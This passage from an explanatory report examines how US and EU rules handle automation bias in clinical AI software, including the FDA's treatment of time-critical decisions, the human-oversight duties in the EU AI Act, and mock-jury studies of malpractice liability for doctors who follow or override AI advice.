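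The agency could instead ask whether the doctor can complete the review in the time available for the decision. It already says that developers may need usability tests to show that their software meets Criterion 4, and that they may use approaches other than those it recommends. A developer could time doctors as they review a mix of right and wrong recommendations, and record how many of the wrong ones they catch. The guidance is ambiguous about whether such a test could show that time-critical software meets the criterion. In one passage, the agency says that it does not consider time-sensitive software to meet the criterion, but in another it describes urgency as a factor it considers.

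A flat rule has advantages too. It takes less work to apply than a separate test of each program, and its result is easier for developers to predict, at least when the decision is plainly urgent. Test results might also be too favourable, since doctors who know someone is timing their review will probably check more carefully than they would on a night shift.

### What device regulation can achieve

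Regulation may make the advice more reliable, though it cannot give a doctor more time. Suppose a program gives wrong advice in 10 of every 100 urgent cases, and doctors follow it in five of them. If the work needed for clearance reduces the wrong advice to six cases, and doctors still follow half of it, they follow wrong advice in three. This benefit would exist even if urgency had no effect on automation bias.

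Regulation can also harm patients if it delays a useful program or stops a developer from making it. Suppose the same program gives right advice in 90 cases, and in eight of them corrects a mistake the doctor would otherwise have made. Even before the improvement, it prevents eight errors and causes at most five. If all the errors are equally serious, every 100 patients treated without the program while its developer seeks clearance suffer at least three extra errors. The improvement raises the net benefit by at least two errors per 100 patients, and by more if the advice that is now right also corrects some of the doctors' mistakes. If the gain is only two errors per 100 patients, the improved program would have to be used for about a year and a half to make up for a one-year delay.

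Small developers may find the cost hardest to bear. In his letter, Cassidy asks whether medical practices that build their own decision support would have to follow all the rules for devices, including paying the agency's user fees. A practice that had to do so might replace an alert with a printed chart, which needs no clearance but is easier to overlook.

### Developments since January 2026

The January guidance still appears to be in force, but US regulators are considering new rules for generative AI, including the language models that now give medical advice. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA's main goals for the 2027 fiscal year include drafting guidance on generative AI. The agency also plans to finish its January 2025 draft guidance on marketing applications for AI-enabled devices and on managing those devices throughout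 their use. It accepted comments on these priorities until 30 November.

In October, US and British regulators discussed rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, has proposed that Congress write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves.

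Language models will make it harder to regulate time-critical software separately. The current rule assumes that a developer intends a program for a particular kind of decision, such as choosing a treatment for chronic back pain. But a doctor can use the same general-purpose language model for chronic pain and for an emergency such as a spinal injury. The developer could state that the model is not for emergencies, but a doctor who used it in one anyway would have no more time to check its answer.

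## Duties of oversight in Europe and liability for overriding AI

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk AI system, whether or not the decisions are urgent, whereas US regulators consider whether a doctor has time to review a program's advice. The Act divides this work between the provider (usually the company that develops the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital). These duties do not yet apply to medical software, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

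### What the Act requires

According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias
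- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all
- stop it safely

The safeguards must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its "context of use". The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For example, a company that sells stroke software could make the software display a note about the blockages it often misses, and tell hospitals to keep a specialist on call. Article 14 does not mention time pressure, but an emergency department is a different context of use from a routine clinic. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, so one doctor may act alone on an AI's diagnosis.

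Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 paper on medical responsibility, argues that clinicians also need enough time to challenge the system. Article 26 does not list time, though a regulator could treat it as part of the necessary support.

### Which medical software, and from when

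Under the EU AI Act, an AI program is high-risk if it falls under one of the product safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. These laws include the EU's medical device rules, which require such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Annex III separately lists high-risk uses of AI, including the triage of emergency patients.

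The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates for both groups:

| | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duties will not cover a system already on the market at that point unless its design later changes significantly. A hospital that buys a sepsis program in 2027 might therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, but it is unclear whether every public hospital counts as a public authority. The European Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements where another product law already gives equivalent protection.

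Providers and deployers already have a weaker duty. The 2026 amendment requires them to support their staff in learning about AI, whereas the original Act required them to ensure that staff knew enough about it. Even thorough teaching may not be sufficient, as Qazi's trial with physicians trained in AI showed.

### Whether a law can enforce awareness

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU's AI Act mentions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that they know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. The drafting history does little to explain why the Act names this one, although the European Parliament had referred to experiments in which people trusted AI over their own judgement.

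Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticize Article 14 for giving the duty to the provider, when many causes of the bias lie with the deployer. A software company controls the screen and the instructions, but the hospital decides how many patients a doctor sees and how long shifts last. They argue that hospitals should share the duty because Article 26 already requires hospitals to provide competent and well-supported staff.

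They also expect some providers to only add a warning about automation bias, which they consider insufficient because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But an inspector cannot directly observe whether someone is aware of the bias, and a single bad decision rarely proves that someone was biased.

The risk ratio gives an idea of how hard the proof would be. Suppose that wrong advice multiplies the risk of error by R and never prevents an error. Of the errors people make after wrong advice, the share caused by the advice is then

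(R − 1) / R

In Goddard's analysis of four healthcare studies, the risk ratio (R) was 1.26, so the advice caused only about 21% of the doctors' and nurses' errors. A court that requires a cause to be more likely than not would need a ratio above 2. Causation can be much easier to prove for commission errors. In Lyell's simple prescribing scenarios, students withheld the safe drug 69.2% of the time after a false alert and 3.3% of the time without alerts, so the false alert caused about 95% of those errors.

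Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the most practical form of proof. An expert could examine the warnings staff received, or check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. Rerunning the decisions as an experiment would be more rigorous but probably too expensive. Experts would also need to know the right answer in each case. In medicine, a biopsy or the patient's later illness often supplies it, but people may never agree on what is fair in hiring, the example Laux and Ruschemeier use.

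Laux and Ruschemeier's analysis contains no evidence that awareness reduces automation bias, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether knowing that an AI makes mistakes helps people. Some measures, such as a lighter workload, could reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the technical standards that will accompany the AI Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They also warn that strong measures against automation bias could lead people to reject good advice.

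### Overriding an AI that was right

Article 14 will entitle doctors to disregard an AI, but it does not protect them if they do so and the patient is harmed. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, a report for Axios, describes research with mock juries led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. The main study appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. In it, 652 US adults read about a radiologist facing a lawsuit over a missed brain bleed, and another 682 read about a missed cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

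The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the case. The radiologist made the same mistake in all of them, but the AI's role varied. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim give these results for the brain bleed:

| Version of the case | Sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
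| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

If the five groups were of equal size, the rise from 56% to 72.9% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 28 percentage points. When the AI found the lung cancer that the radiologist had missed, 78.7% of jurors sided with the plaintiff. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist if they also knew the AI's error rate.

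Jurors may have been partly justified. If software found the bleed, it was probably visible, and a careful radiologist might have seen it. But jurors consider only the case that went wrong, not the many false alarms the same radiologist may have been right to reject.

Fear of a lawsuit could lead a radiologist to accept an alert they believe is false. This pressure is probably strongest when a mistake could kill or disable the patient, because a minor injury is seldom worth the cost of suing. The result would often be an extra scan, a kind of defensive medicine that worries Bernstein. Deferring could do more harm in a suspected stroke, where a team that accepts a false report of bleeding would withhold the clot-dissolving drug, and the patient could lose the chance to recover.

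The law could also make doctors more comfortable accepting an AI's all-clear. Jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who missed the bleed when an AI whose all-clear results were usually right had also missed it than when the radiologist had worked without AI. A radiologist who knew this would have less reason to keep searching a scan after the AI found nothing.

In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people considered another radiologist who had rejected a correct AI report of bleeding. The share who sided with the plaintiff was 74.7% when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, and 52.9% when the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it.

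AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, but the radiologist disagreed with the AI in both versions. Jurors more likely thought that two readings showed greater care. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of reading twice from that of reading first without the AI. The distinction would matter in an emergency, when a second reading takes time.

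These studies measured the opinions of mock jurors, so they do not show whether doctors defer to AI more for fear of being sued. The participants also read short descriptions instead of sitting through a trial with opposing experts. Bettelheim reports few legal precedents for cases involving AI.

### Following an AI that was wrong

Doctors can also lose a lawsuit for following wrong advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

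Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case. The average ratings were:

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI for it | Standard dose, AI against it | High dose, AI for it | High dose, AI against it |
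|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Every group judged a doctor more leniently for giving a dose with the AI's support than for giving the same dose against its advice. Among US adults, the AI's support made ratings 1.22 points more lenient in 2020, for either dose, but only 0.42 points more lenient in 2023. The two samples came from different survey companies, so attitudes may have changed less than the ratings did.

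Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors have a strong legal incentive to accept an AI's advice when it matches standard care. When it does not, accepting and rejecting it carry about the same legal risk. They caution that people might judge a case differently if the stakes or time pressure were different.

A doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely the patient is to come to harm, as Tobia and colleagues point out. Suppose that every injured patient sues and that, as in the brain bleed study, the doctor loses 73% of cases after overriding the AI and 50% after following it. If following the advice carries a 10% chance of harm and overriding it carries an 8% chance, the doctor's risk of losing a lawsuit is

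- after following the advice: 0.10 × 0.50 = 5.0%
- after overriding it: 0.08 × 0.73 ≈ 5.8%

Overriding is better for the patient but legally riskier for the doctor. On these figures, it becomes legally safer only if it reduces the chance of harm by almost a third. A doctor who is sure the advice is dangerous would therefore still be legally safer rejecting it. The legal incentive to follow the advice is most harmful when the doctor has moderate doubts.

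In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. If such a law protected doctors who followed wrong advice but not those who overrode right advice, it would give doctors more reason to defer to the AI. In the example above, if the 50% fell to 20%, overriding would have to reduce the chance of harm by almost three-quarters to be the safer choice. The association also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. Error rates could help doctors in court, since the mock jurors were more lenient when given them.

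### Not looking and not believing

How blameworthy a doctor is for following wrong advice can depend on what the doctor knew. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, the person has seen that evidence and follows the system anyway.

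Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as negligence, because the person should have looked. Their example is Lyell's students, who made errors after failing to check the alerts. In a hospital, a log showing that a doctor never opened the relevant test result would be good evidence of this failure.

But Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if the person could realistically have used it. If an emergency doctor has one minute to act and would need five to search the chart, the evidence in the chart is not accessible. Jovchevski and colleagues would therefore not call the resulting error automation bias. More of the blame would then belong to a hospital that gave the doctor too many patients or a developer that made the evidence hard to find.

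In the strong form, the fault is treating the system as a higher authority and giving up one's own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people decided whether to cooperate with a stranger. Of those who had judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% when an AI recommended it. The same recommendation from a human expert had no significant effect. Their medical example is the pathologists in Rosbach's study who abandoned correct estimates. This example is less certain, because some of them may have changed their minds just because they looked again.

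Following advice against contrary evidence can be justified. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on a task they cannot check. A generalist who defers to an AI that is right in 83% of very hard cases has a good defence even if the AI is wrong this time. It is harder to defend a doctor who knows that the stroke software often misses blockages in a certain artery, suspects one there from the patient's symptoms, and still accepts an all-clear result.

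A doctor who follows advice they doubt to avoid a lawsuit may not be showing automation bias in either form. Jovchevski and colleagues say that institutions cause this kind of deference. They mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the reliability of tools that predict reoffending but preferred to use them because this reduced their professional risk. Warnings about automation bias would do little for such a doctor, who already suspects that the advice is wrong. A hospital policy of supporting doctors who record a sound reason for overriding the software would address the cause more directly.

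Recording a first opinion could also work against a doctor. If the doctor writes down the correct diagnosis and then switches to the AI's wrong one, the patient's lawyer can show that the doctor had the right answer and gave it up. The follow-up experiment with mock jurors covered only a radiologist who stuck to a wrong reading, so it doesn't indicate how a jury would treat a doctor who switched.
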